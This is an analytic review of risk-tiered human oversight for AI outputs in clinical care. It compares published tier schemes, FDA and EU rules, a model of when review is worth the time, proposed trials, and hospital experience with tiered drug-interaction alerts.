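Explanations, citations and pauses leave clinicians to work out which advice to doubt. Tiered schemes partly settle this in advance by specifying how much checking each kind of output gets. Some sort outputs by clinical task, and others by the type of statement the AI makes. A hospital committee may assign the tier before anyone uses the software, or a clinician may assign it while reading a draft. In one scheme, AI systems do most of the sorting.

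### Tiers by clinical task

*Self-regulating the use of large language models in clinical practice* (Mohammad, Jimenez-Solem and colleagues, 2026) sorts uses of language models into four tiers by how much harm an error could do. Clinicians would lead the scheme within each hospital, alongside any legal requirements. The tiers are based on judgement rather than a formal calculation of probabilities.

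Low-risk uses, such as explaining asthma to patients or answering billing questions, require approved prompts and human sign-off before anything leaves the hospital. Moderate-risk uses, such as summarising records or warning about drug interactions, inform care without deciding it. For these, a clinician must confirm each output, and the hospital must train staff about automation bias and audit the results.

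High-risk uses, such as recommending a treatment plan or writing a discharge summary, directly influence important decisions. The hospital must validate them clinically, define their intended use, get approval from several disciplines and monitor them continuously. Mohammad and colleagues strongly discourage critical uses, such as autonomous prescribing, in routine care without regulatory approval, safety trials, explicit consent and a way for a human to intervene in real time.

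The critical tier also includes research on patient data, where the main danger is probably to privacy. A real-time override could stop an AI system from prescribing the wrong drug, but it would do little to keep patient data private. A single scale of harm can therefore put uses that need different safeguards in the same tier.

*A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tiers for Australian intensive care units. The six authors agreed on the tiers over several rounds of discussion, considering how badly an error could harm the patient, whether the clinician could reverse the decision, and how much independent judgement the clinician would need to use the output safely.

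Tier 1 covers discharge summaries, handover notes and teaching materials. Clinicians may use a model informally for these tasks if they review the output first. Tier 2 covers outputs that inform clinical reasoning, such as a summary of a complex case for the ward round. The clinician must verify these against the patient's record or an authoritative source, and a senior clinician must review any that inform the patient's management. Tier 3 covers drug doses, ventilator settings, triage and end-of-life decisions, where language models should have no role outside governed research or controlled pilots.

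The tier depends on how someone will use the output. A trainee's question to a model about resuscitation is Tier 1 if she is preparing for an exam. It is Tier 2 if she might apply the answer to a patient, because a wrong sequence of steps could do harm in an emergency.

The clinician assigns the tier by answering three questions: whether an error could directly harm the patient, whether the decision is reversible, and whether acting on the output requires autonomous clinical judgement. The answers can conflict, because a "yes" to the first question points to Tier 2 or 3 and a "yes" to the second points to Tier 1. A wrong drug dose can get a "yes" to both, since it may cause a fatal bleed but the clinician can correct it before then.

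Devanand and colleagues also warn of "tier creep", in which clinicians start with a Tier 1 task and gradually let the output shape their clinical reasoning. They advise clinicians to reassess the tier periodically and to treat anything that informs a patient's management as at least Tier 2. This safeguard works only if clinicians notice the change, which may be hard when they are busy and the output reads well.

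Tier 1 uses light checks on the assumption that errors are easy to spot and reverse. The study of patient messages by Biro and colleagues casts doubt on this, since most of the physicians missed each error in the AI's drafts. Discharge summaries differ from patient messages, but clinicians checking them also have to find mistakes in fluent text.

Devanand and colleagues set tiers by clinical consequence, not by how advanced the model is, so a better model would not move drug dosing out of Tier 3. Yet they justify Tier 3 partly by arguing that its tasks exceed the validated capabilities of current models. New evidence could change that claim about reliability, and their literature search ended in January 2025. They describe the framework as a source of hypotheses that still needs prospective testing, not as a guideline ready for use.

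Even schemes that sort by task disagree about simple tasks such as summarizing. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of AI in meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment, classifies case summaries as low risk. Mohammad and colleagues put record summaries in the moderate tier because a summary may leave out a critical detail. Wu and colleagues' results support the moderate tier, since most of the severe errors they found were omissions.

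### Tiers by type of statement

Akgün and Akgün (2026), in *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare*, sort outputs by the kind of knowledge they appear to offer.

| Tier | Type of output | Example | Required check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft or summary | A referral letter assembled from the patient's record | A clinician reviews it before sending |
| 2 | Reminder or checklist item | A note that a patient on long-term steroids has not had a bone density scan | A traceable source and a log of whether the clinician acted |
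| 3 | Hypothesis or suggestion | Possible diagnoses for unexplained lung disease | Independent clinical validation and a documented reason for accepting or rejecting it |
| 4 | Evidence claim | A statement that two drugs interact dangerously | A citation to primary evidence and a formal audit by the hospital |

The hospital's AI governance committee assigns the tier before deployment, based on the system's intended use and the riskiest output it might produce. Clinical teams carry out the daily checks, and the hospital is accountable for them.

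Three kinds of trigger move an interaction to a higher tier:

- The system produces content typical of a higher tier, as when a drafting tool writes that a drug is contraindicated.
- A clinician asks for such content, for instance by asking a summarising tool which diagnosis fits the symptoms.
- The system departs from its validated use, such as by adding unrequested diagnoses to a note.

The hospital's system then flags the interaction in the audit trail and alerts the clinical team. The whole interaction must meet the requirements of the highest tier it reaches.

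Akgün and Akgün illustrate this with a Tier 3 system that suggests diagnoses for complex lung disease but also produces a drug interaction alert, which is a Tier 4 claim. A junior clinician accepts the alert without checking it and makes an inappropriate change to the patient's medicines. If the triggers had worked, a senior clinician would have had to verify the alert first. Akgün and Akgün therefore treat the missing check as a failure of governance as well as an individual mistake.

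The committee assigns a tier to the whole deployment, but the triggers work only if a person or a program also classifies individual outputs. Software could easily search for the word "contraindicated", but a new dose in a list of medicines would be harder to detect because the line would look like all the others.

A higher tier also does not always mean greater danger. A claim that two mild skin creams interact would be Tier 4, while a list of possible diagnoses that leaves out a heart attack would be Tier 3. This fits poorly with Akgün and Akgün's stated aim of matching oversight to clinical risk.

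Akgün and Akgün recommend that clinics with few resources stay within Tiers 1 and 2 unless they have outside support, and keep at least a yes-or-no record of whether someone reviewed each output. They also warn about oversight that exists only on paper, which a yes-or-no record would do little to prevent. They state that their tiers lack empirical validation and propose four hypotheses to test.

### Zones by accuracy and shared errors

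Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) propose four zones of oversight, based on whether clinicians or the AI are more accurate and whether they make different errors. Whether their errors differ matters because a reviewer who would have made the same mistake as the AI is unlikely to catch it.

Suppose an AI system gets 90 of 100 cases right and a clinician working alone gets 80 right. If she would also have been wrong in all ten cases the AI gets wrong, she cannot correct any of its errors and can only add new ones, by overruling it in the ten other cases she gets wrong. If she would have been right in all ten, a perfect method of choosing between their answers would get every case right.

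In practice, clinicians' errors and AI errors partly overlap. In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists working alone were right on about half of the images that the AI got wrong, so they could have corrected those errors if they had known when to prefer their own judgement.

To apply such zones, a hospital would need to test its clinicians and the AI on the same cases, and test them again whenever the model changed. Tiers based on the consequences of an error do not need this data, and they account for severity, which accuracy and overlap do not measure.

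### AI agents that escalate cases

In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) give most of the checking to AI agents, which are language models instructed to act as nurses, physicians or specialists. For each case, one software component chooses the expertise needed, and another places each agent in one of three tiers.

Agents at the lowest tier in use rate the risk from low to critical, state their confidence, give their reasons and recommend whether to escalate. The case moves to the next tier if any agent recommends it or the group agrees to it, but agents in that tier can refuse the case. A final agent combines all the opinions into a decision. The agents can also request human review. They often requested it even when they were highly confident, mainly in cases they rated as high or critical risk, so their requests depended on the level of risk as well as on their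 uncertainty.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on five sets of questions and prompts. These are the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Test | What it measured | Tiered system | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Share of replies to risky medical prompts that an AI grader found appropriate | 64.6% | 60.6% |
| SafetyBench | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about physical and mental health | 92.0% | 91.3% |
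| Medical Triage | How often choices matched a specified ethical preference, such as fairness | 62.0% | 57.1% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Share of misleading image-and-text attacks that it resisted | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| MedSafetyBench | Harmfulness of replies to unethical requests, from 1 to 5 | 4.85 | 4.81 |

None of these tests measured clinicians' reliance or harm to patients. The tiered system's lead clearly exceeded its reported margin of error on only one of the first four tests, triage. The last result is hard to interpret because the paper defines lower harmfulness scores as safer but counts 4.85, the highest score of any method, as the best.

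Another experiment came closer to testing tiering itself by changing how the agents were arranged. The adaptive system scored more than 3.2% higher for safety than versions with every agent in the same tier, but did only slightly better than a single model that played all the roles.

Removing the first-tier agents reduced safety the most, although that tier had three agents and the top tier had only one. Putting the strongest models in the first tier worked nearly as well as using them everywhere. This makes sense because an error that the first tier fails to escalate never reaches the higher tiers. A hospital that gives the first check to its least experienced staff might have the same weakness, but Kim and colleagues tested this only with AI agents.

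Kim and colleagues also ran a study with clinicians, in which expert feedback raised the system's accuracy on triage scenarios from 40% to 60%. This suggests that doctors can correct the system, but it does not show that the tiers helped them do so. They acknowledge that benchmarks simplify clinical practice and that agents built on the same model may share its errors. The lack of clinical testing is common in this field. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and found that research was still largely limited to benchmarks and other controlled settings.

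### The FDA's guidance on decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, so the legal definition of a device divides software into tiers. Congress excluded some decision support software from that definition in 2016, as the law firm Cooley describes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The FDA explains how it interprets this exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance it revised in January 2026.

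Software must meet four criteria to qualify for the exemption:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

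Software that gives one specific recommendation normally fails the third criterion and counts as a device. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. In practice, the guidance creates three classes: exempt software, devices the FDA chooses not to regulate, and devices it regulates.

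The fourth criterion addresses automation bias, which the FDA considers worse in urgent situations because clinicians have too little time to weigh other information. The agency therefore does not treat software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as meeting this criterion. It may leave software unregulated if it predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems, but not if it predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, also remains a regulated device.

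The previous guidance, from 2022, dealt with urgency under the third criterion. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* says that moving it to the fourth criterion gives developers more flexibility, but that urgency still makes regulation more likely.

The FDA's fourth criterion requires that clinicians be able to check a recommendation, but it cannot ensure that they will check it well. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, wrong advice misled physicians who had ample time, and in Chanda and colleagues' study, it misled physicians who inspected the AI's sources. Software could therefore meet the criterion and still cause over-reliance.

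The FDA's classes also differ from tiers based on the consequences of an error. Software that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient can be exempt from device regulation if it shows the studies behind the ranking, even though a wrong choice could be fatal. Software that counts cells in a digital slide is a device because it analyses an image.

### The EU's human-oversight duty

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the AI Act's oversight duty for high-risk systems, requires oversight to be proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider, usually the developer, must build suitable oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the hospital to apply. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

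The provider must also enable the people overseeing the system to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the medical students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment followed faulty alerts despite a warning that some would be wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address how a system's design and context of use cause the bias. It also discusses the difficulty of enforcing the awareness duty.

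Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two people to confirm a result only when the system is used for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. It sets no number of reviewers for medical AI, so providers and hospitals must work out what oversight is proportionate.

The duty does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product law, including medical devices. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect for them will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

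The rules for medical devices could change again before 2028. The July regulation lets the European Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* describes a separate December 2025 proposal to make medical device law the main regime for devices that use AI.

### One drug dose under three schemes

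Suppose an 84-year-old woman who weighs 52 kilograms is going home after intensive care. She needs apixaban, a blood thinner, for atrial fibrillation. A language model drafts her discharge summary, finds no discharge dose in her record and adds the usual one, 5 mg twice a day. At her age and weight she should take half that, and the full dose increases her risk of serious bleeding.

| Scheme | Tier of the summary | Tier of the dose | What the scheme requires |
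|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammad and colleagues | High | High as a personal treatment recommendation, moderate as drug information | Validation, approval and monitoring of the system for high-risk use |
| Devanand and colleagues | 1 | 3 | No use of the model's dose outside governed research or a controlled pilot |
| Akgün and Akgün | 1 | 3 as a suggestion, 4 as an evidence claim | Independent validation with a documented reason in Tier 3, or a citation and formal audit in Tier 4 |

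The schemes differ on how to oversee AI-drafted summaries, even before dosing is considered. Mohammad and colleagues would have the hospital validate the drafting system before using it, while Devanand and colleagues would let a clinician use a model informally if she reviewed the draft.

The proposals also differ on whether the model may suggest a dose. Mohammad and colleagues would allow it in a validated system. Akgün and Akgün would allow it if a clinician checked that particular dose and recorded her reasons. Under their scheme, "Apixaban 5 mg twice a day" could count as a suggestion, but adding that guidelines recommend this dose would make it an evidence claim. Devanand and colleagues would have the clinician disregard the model's suggestion and work out the dose without it.

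Each scheme could miss the error in a different way. A system might pass Mohammad and colleagues' validation because its summaries are accurate overall, and still produce this mistake. Under the other two schemes, someone or something has to notice that the model chose the dose instead of copying it from the record, but chosen and copied doses look identical in the draft. Software could help by comparing every dose in the summary with the patient's prescriptions and flagging any without a match, though it would not catch a wrong dose that a doctor had already prescribed.

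The FDA's guidance does not give a clear answer either. Software that gathers medication needs and follow-up instructions for discharge papers can be exempt. But if it recommends a single specific dose, that could count as a treatment directive, which would make that function a device. The FDA might still choose not to regulate the function if only one dose was appropriate and the clinician could review the basis for it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA's view of the full range of clinical documentation tools remains unclear.

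## When should tiering reduce harm, and what results would count against it?

None of the three schemes applied to the apixaban dose includes an estimate of how much harm its checks would prevent. A simple calculation can show when a check is worth making, when tiers should do better than checking everything equally, and which findings would show that tiers do not do better.

### When a check is worth making

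A check prevents harm only if the output is wrong and the reviewer corrects it. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, S the harm if someone acts on the error, and d the chance that the reviewer corrects the error. The average harm prevented per check is p × S × d.

A reviewer can also do harm by overturning an output that was right. If f is the chance that she overturns a right output and T is the harm this does, a check causes (1 − p) × f × T units of harm on average. It also has a cost, c, which is mostly the reviewer's time. The check is therefore worth making when:

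p·S·d > (1 − p)·f·T + c

Tiering by consequence sorts outputs by how dangerous an error would be (S), and tiering by reliability sorts them by how likely an error is (p). Neither accounts for the chance that a check finds the error (d). If that chance is zero, checking prevents no harm, however likely or dangerous the error is.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested what happens when a review queue does consider d. They built 720 answers from financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and simulated a reviewer with time to check only 144. One queue ranked answers by how likely they were to be wrong. The other multiplied that likelihood by how fixable the error seemed and how much it mattered. Both queues caught about 40% of the wrong answers, but the first caught about 43 errors that the reviewer could fix from the available evidence, and the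 second caught about 102.

The queue that considered fixability also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because these tended to be harder to fix. In a hospital, a reviewer who can't fix a dangerous recommendation can still block it or ask a specialist, so d should include those responses. No human reviewers took part, and Park and colleagues set the fixability scores themselves.

To use the rule, a hospital has to express harm and staff time in the same unit. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses minutes of work. In one example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and missing it adds 600 minutes of work later. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Converting a fatal bleed into minutes of staff time is much harder.

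The burden of a check also rises when other work is waiting. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) derive a similar threshold for reviewers with a queue of tasks. A reviewer should check a draft only if its chance of being wrong exceeds c ÷ (effectiveness of review × loss from a missed error), where c is the burden of the check. In their illustration, making risky drafts more common lengthened the queue and raised this threshold from about 11% to 33%. A reviewer following the rule would then skip checking a draft with a 30% chance of error. This result is mathematical and not an observation of real reviewers, but it suggests a hospital could weaken its checks by sending too many outputs to the top tier.

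### A worked example

If staff time is fixed, a hospital can compare ways of using it without converting minutes into units of harm. Suppose reviewers have 1,000 minutes for 1,000 AI outputs. One hundred outputs are high-risk, with 5% wrong and 20 units of harm per error. The other 900 are low-risk, with 2% wrong and 1 unit of harm per error. Without review, the five high-risk errors cause 100 units of harm and the 18 low-risk errors cause 18. For simplicity, assume reviewers never overturn a correct output.

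| Use of reviewers' time | High-risk errors caught | Low-risk errors caught | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 0% | 118 |
| Uniform: 1 minute per output | 40% | 40% | 70.8 |
| Tiered: 5.5 minutes per high-risk output, 0.5 per low-risk output | 80% | 20% | 34.4 |
| Tiered, but the extra time finds no more errors | 40% | 20% | 74.4 |
| Tiered, but reviewers skip the low tier | 80% | 0% | 38 |

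Tiering can halve the remaining harm here because the high-risk outputs account for 85% of the harm but get only 10% of the time under uniform review. If reviewers catch no more errors in 5.5 minutes than in one, tiering leaves more harm than uniform review. But they need to catch only about 44% of high-risk errors, instead of 40%, for tiering to leave less.

How much extra time helps depends on why reviewers miss errors. Lijo assumes that each additional minute catches the same share of the remaining errors. If one minute catches 40%, then 5.5 minutes would catch 94% and half a minute 23%, and tiering would leave only 20 units of harm. Bartolucci and Vivo allow for errors that no amount of review will find. For example, a physician who doesn't know that a cryptococcal infection is a reason to delay HIV drugs could reread the advice for an hour without noticing the error.

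Tiering can also fail when outputs are put in the wrong tier. If reviewers skip the low tier, tiering does worse than uniform review once about 41% of high-risk outputs are labeled low-risk. If reviewers still catch 20% of the errors in the low tier, that threshold rises to about 61%. At the 41% threshold, reviewers would be using only about a third of their 1,000 minutes, so they would have time for other checks.

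Mislabelling on this scale is plausible. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 California emergency departments, where nurses sorted patients into five levels of urgency. The nurses placed only 66% of the patients who turned out to need critical treatment in the top two levels, so they rated about a third too low. They also placed about 17% of the other patients in the top two levels.

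If a hospital sorted the outputs in the example with the same accuracy, its high tier would grow from 100 outputs to about 215. Reviewers who still spent half a minute on each low-tier output would have 2.8 minutes for each high-tier one. They would need to catch about 54% of the high-tier errors for tiering to match uniform review.

AI systems can mislabel cases too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* examined a system that scores mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening detected, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which come to light between screenings. If only the top score triggered a second reading, the mammograms for more than half of the interval cancers would be read just once. Some of these cancers may not have been visible on the mammogram, in which case a second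 reader would have missed them too.

Overturning correct outputs matters most in the low tier, because checks there prevent little harm. A half-minute check of a low-risk output prevents an average of 0.004 units of harm. If overturning a correct output causes 1 unit of harm, these checks cause more harm than they prevent once reviewers overturn more than about one correct output in 245. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment rejected about one correct recommendation in six, though rejecting a correct low-risk output may often cause much less than 1 unit of harm.

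### Results that would count against tiering

The example suggests six results that would count against tiering:

- Raters disagree about which tier an output belongs in.
- Outputs in higher tiers do not cause more harm when nobody reviews them.
- Reviewers catch no more errors in the top tier than they would with uniform review.
- Errors become more common or more serious in the low tier.
- Tier labels change clinicians' acceptance of right and wrong advice equally.
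- Uniform review prevents as much harm for the same staff time.

There is already some evidence that raters disagree about harm. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*, asked three radiology physicians to grade the likely consequences of wrong answers as low, moderate or high. On average, two physicians gave the same grade 46% of the time, compared with 34% expected by chance. This gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, a study of AI answers about bone stress injuries, also found that reviewers agreed less about harm than about any other aspect of the answers.

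Raters can agree much more often when the criteria are narrow. In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, two evaluators assigned the same risk class to 119 of 120 AI answers about complications of wisdom tooth surgery. But the scoring criteria were constrained, and the ratings varied little in several categories. Raters may also find it easier to classify whole tasks than single answers, although the published schemes classify even summaries of patient records differently.

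Raters could agree perfectly on tiers that don't predict harm. Many hospitals similarly classify clinical trials by risk to decide how closely to monitor each one. von Niederhäusern, Orleth and colleagues (2017), in *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*, reviewed 43 studies monitored this way in Basel. Monitors tended to find fewer problems in high-risk studies than in the others, although the plan called for more regular visits to the high-risk studies.

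This is weak evidence against risk tiers in general. Only nine of the studies were high-risk, and their staff may have been more careful. About 95% of the problems concerned administration or patients' rights, such as incorrectly dated consent forms, and only 1% concerned patient safety. Tiering by consequence can also be right even if the higher tier contains fewer errors, provided those errors do enough harm, so the proper test is whether p × S is larger in the higher tier.

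Whether top-tier review catches more errors probably depends on the kind of error as well as the time available. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an AI draft that listed procedures nobody had performed, including a splint. Five of six physicians removed them, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. Anyone who had treated the patient could easily recognise this error. Most physicians in Biro and colleagues' study missed errors that took more medical judgement to recognise, such as one involving the signs of diabetic ketoacidosis. A top tier that gives the same reviewer more time may therefore catch fewer errors than one that sends the output to someone with different knowledge.

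Errors in the low tier could become more common because few people are looking for them, or because clinicians gradually use low-tier tools for riskier work. In the example, if this happened only under tiering, low-risk errors would have to rise from 2% to about 7% of outputs before uniform review did better. A hospital that audited only its high-risk outputs would not notice the increase. Audits of the low tier need to be large, since Lijo calculates that an auditor would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% are wrong.

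A low-risk label could also lead reviewers to stop checking. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that compared drafts, each containing nine figures, with companies' financial filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per draft than when given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts rather than none. Even with accurate information, it tended to check either everything or nothing. The prompt gave this reviewer explicit penalties for checking and for errors, so people may behave differently.

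If labels shift acceptance of right and wrong advice equally, that would count against the claim that tiers improve calibration, but the labels might still reduce harm. Suppose a "high risk" label makes clinicians reject 20 percentage points more of both kinds of advice. Among the 100 high-risk outputs, they would reject 1 more wrong output and 19 more right ones. Rejecting the wrong output would prevent 20 units of harm, so the label would reduce harm overall as long as rejecting a right output did less than about 1.05 units. A study of labels therefore needs to report how often clinicians reject each kind of advice and how those rejections affect harm.

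The closest test of tiered against uniform checking also comes from clinical trials. In *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 trials to either extensive monitoring of every patient's data or lighter monitoring based on risk. Independent auditors then looked for major violations of the rules that protect patients and data. The two approaches had almost the same effect, with a difference of −0.04 on a log-odds scale (95% confidence interval −0.40 to 0.33). This was well within the limit of 0.60 that the researchers had set for calling the lighter approach no worse.

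This result is encouraging for tiering, because extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as much time on site. However, auditors found major violations in 62% of the patients they examined, so neither kind of monitoring may have prevented many violations. If so, lighter monitoring that treated every site the same might have done equally well. The study had no group monitored this way, and it excluded high-risk trials.

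### Four published hypotheses

Akgün and Akgün propose four hypotheses for testing their framework and state what would refute each one.

| Hypothesis | Result that would refute it | Proposed study |
|---|---|---|
| H1: Trust depends on the type of oversight and its fit to the clinical situation, so a general statement that humans oversee the AI does not restore it | General statements work as well as oversight matched to the tier and situation | A randomised experiment measuring clinicians' calibration and error detection with simulated AI outputs |
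| H2: Phrases such as "EU AI Act compliant" increase trust, but also over-reliance when the output contains misinformation | The phrases do not increase over-reliance | An experiment in which clinicians see outputs labelled "certified" or "uncertified", with planted misinformation |
| H3: Trust makes clinicians want to use AI partly because they see it as a source of authoritative knowledge | Perceived authority plays no part in the link between trust and intended use | A survey across specialties and institutions |
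| H4: Required sources, layers of verification and audit trails make language models less susceptible to misinformation in authoritative clinical language | Susceptibility does not fall when hospitals introduce these safeguards | A before-and-after study in hospitals that adopt tiers |

H1 comes closest to testing tiering, but the proposed experiment would compare specific instructions with vague ones. If clinicians did better with tier-specific instructions, the improvement might come from the extra detail rather than the tiering. The experiment would need another group given equally detailed instructions that were the same for every output. If that group did as well as the tiered group, the result would count against tiering even though H1 had not been refuted.

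The case for tiers doesn't depend on H2 or H3. Refuting H2 would undermine the idea of an "epistemic placebo", Akgün and Akgün's term for oversight that looks reassuring but lacks something essential, such as a qualified reviewer or a record of decisions. H3 concerns why clinicians want to use AI, and a survey taken at one time can't establish whether perceived authority causes that intention.

Akgün and Akgün present H4 as the test of patient safety. They cite a study in which 20 language models accepted false medical claims 31.7% of the time, and 46.1% when the claims were written in the style of hospital discharge notes. A fall in these rates would show that the models' outputs had improved, but not that fewer patients were harmed. In a before-and-after study, a software update could also cause the fall. A fairer test would introduce the safeguards at randomly chosen hospitals and keep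 the model the same at every hospital in the study.

### A trial that would isolate tiering

To isolate the effect of tiering, a trial has to hold both the AI system and total staff time constant. Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*) held neither constant. It compared AI-supported screening, in which the AI's risk score determined the number of readers, with standard reading by two radiologists without AI. The AI group also needed 44.2% less reading work, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, so the trial's results can't be attributed to tiering alone.

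Researchers could begin with a simulation in which clinicians review the same set of outputs, some with planted errors, in one of four randomly assigned groups:

- Uniform review: clinicians spend equal time on every output and see no tier labels.
- Labels only: clinicians see the labels but still spend equal time on every output.
- Tiered review: clinicians see the labels and spend more time on high-risk outputs.
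- Shuffled tiers: clinicians follow the same procedure as in tiered review, but the researchers assign the labels at random.

The labels-only group would show whether any benefit came from the labels or from the extra time. The shuffled group would show whether accurate sorting mattered. With the numbers in the worked example, shuffled tiers would leave about 87 units of harm, more than under uniform review, so a trial that found no difference between shuffled and accurate tiers would be strong evidence against the theory. Shuffling should be done only in simulations, because in a real hospital it would give some dangerous outputs lighter checks.

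Time spent sorting outputs into tiers should count as review time. If someone spent six seconds on each output, sorting would take 100 of the 1,000 minutes. Time limits should also be realistic. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded conversations, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, so one minute per note would allow only a very light check.

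The main outcome should be the harm remaining after review, including harm from overturning correct outputs. Specialists who don't know which group an output came from should judge that harm, using severity ratings agreed before the trial. Brosteanu and colleagues similarly used auditors who did not know how each site had been monitored and who counted only violations still present at the audit.

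A study would need about 384 high-risk errors per group to detect a rise in the share caught from 40% to 50%. If these errors were as rare as in the example, a clinician who spent 20 hours reviewing 1,200 outputs, at one minute each, would see only six. Each group would therefore need 64 clinicians, and somewhat more to allow for some clinicians being consistently better at catching errors than others. Planting more errors would make the study cheaper but less realistic.

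If tiers worked in the simulation, a hospital trial could compare tiered with uniform review of real outputs. It should randomise whole wards or clinics. Auditors would have to examine about 7,700 high-risk outputs per group to find 384 high-risk errors in each, before any correction for clustering. They would also need a random sample from the low tier. A pilot study would help, because these numbers are hard to guess. Brosteanu and colleagues assumed when planning their study that 5% to 10% of patients would have major violations.

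The hospital's software should record what reviewers actually do, since a trial can fail because nobody followed the tiers. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, suggest useful measures, though they have not tested them. These include the average review time per case, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change, and the share of escalated cases that needed a higher tier. The share of outputs changed is informative only if auditors check whether the changes were right.

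Before the trial starts, the researchers should state the smallest reduction in harm that would justify the extra complexity of tiers. If the confidence interval ruled out a reduction that large, the trial would count against tiering. A lack of statistical significance alone would not count against it, because a small trial could easily miss a worthwhile benefit.

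## What did severity tiers do in drug alerts and medication checks?

Hospitals sorted drug warnings into tiers long before anyone proposed doing the same with AI outputs. When a clinician orders a drug, prescribing software compares it with the patient's other medicines and shows an alert if a pair is on a list of known interactions. Many of these alerts are trivial, and clinicians who see too many may overlook the important ones, a problem called alert fatigue.

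Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, introduced three tiers of drug interaction alerts in 2001 to reduce this problem. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) describes how they work. The top tier is a hard stop, so the clinician cannot order the new drug without cancelling the old one. It covers pairs that patients should never take together, such as sildenafil (Viagra) and nitrates for heart disease. The middle tier interrupts the clinician, who can continue after giving a reason. The lowest tier is a note on the screen that needs no response.

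Hard stops were rare. In one year, 1,510 clinicians in 31 primary care practices received 16,603 alerts, of which 73 were in the top tier (hard stops), 3,770 in the middle and 12,760 in the lowest. That is about one hard stop a year for every 20 clinicians.

### Two hospitals with the same list of interactions

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two teaching hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service. Only one presented its alerts in tiers. The researchers examined 71,350 alerts from one year and counted how often clinicians changed their orders to avoid the interaction.

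Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the hospital without them. With tiers, these alerts were hard stops, so clinicians had no alternative. The 34% is more informative because it shows that clinicians dismissed about two thirds of the most severe alerts when they could.

The middle tier is a better test of whether tiers affect clinicians' attention, because clinicians at both hospitals could override these alerts. They accepted 29% of them at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the hospital without. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation slide on these results, suggests that fewer interruptions at the hospital with tiers probably reduced alert fatigue.

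However, the two hospitals also had different clinicians, patients and ordering software, and such differences can matter almost as much as tiers appear to. Clinicians in the primary care practices, which also had three tiers, accepted 46% of middle-tier alerts during the same year, 17 percentage points more than clinicians at the hospital with tiers. The gap between the two hospitals was 19 points.

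### A hospital that weakened its tiers

In May 2015, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced the prescribing software in its outpatient clinics with a commercial system from Epic. The old software had the three tiers described above. In the hospital's version of the new system, every alert interrupted the clinician, she could dismiss any of them, and the tiers differed only in their colour, icon and label. These are the results for the six months before and after the change:

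| Measure | Strong tiers | Weak tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupting interaction alerts per 100 orders | About 2 | About 11 |
| Top-tier alerts accepted | 100% | 8.4% |
| Middle-tier alerts accepted | 29.3% | 7.5% |
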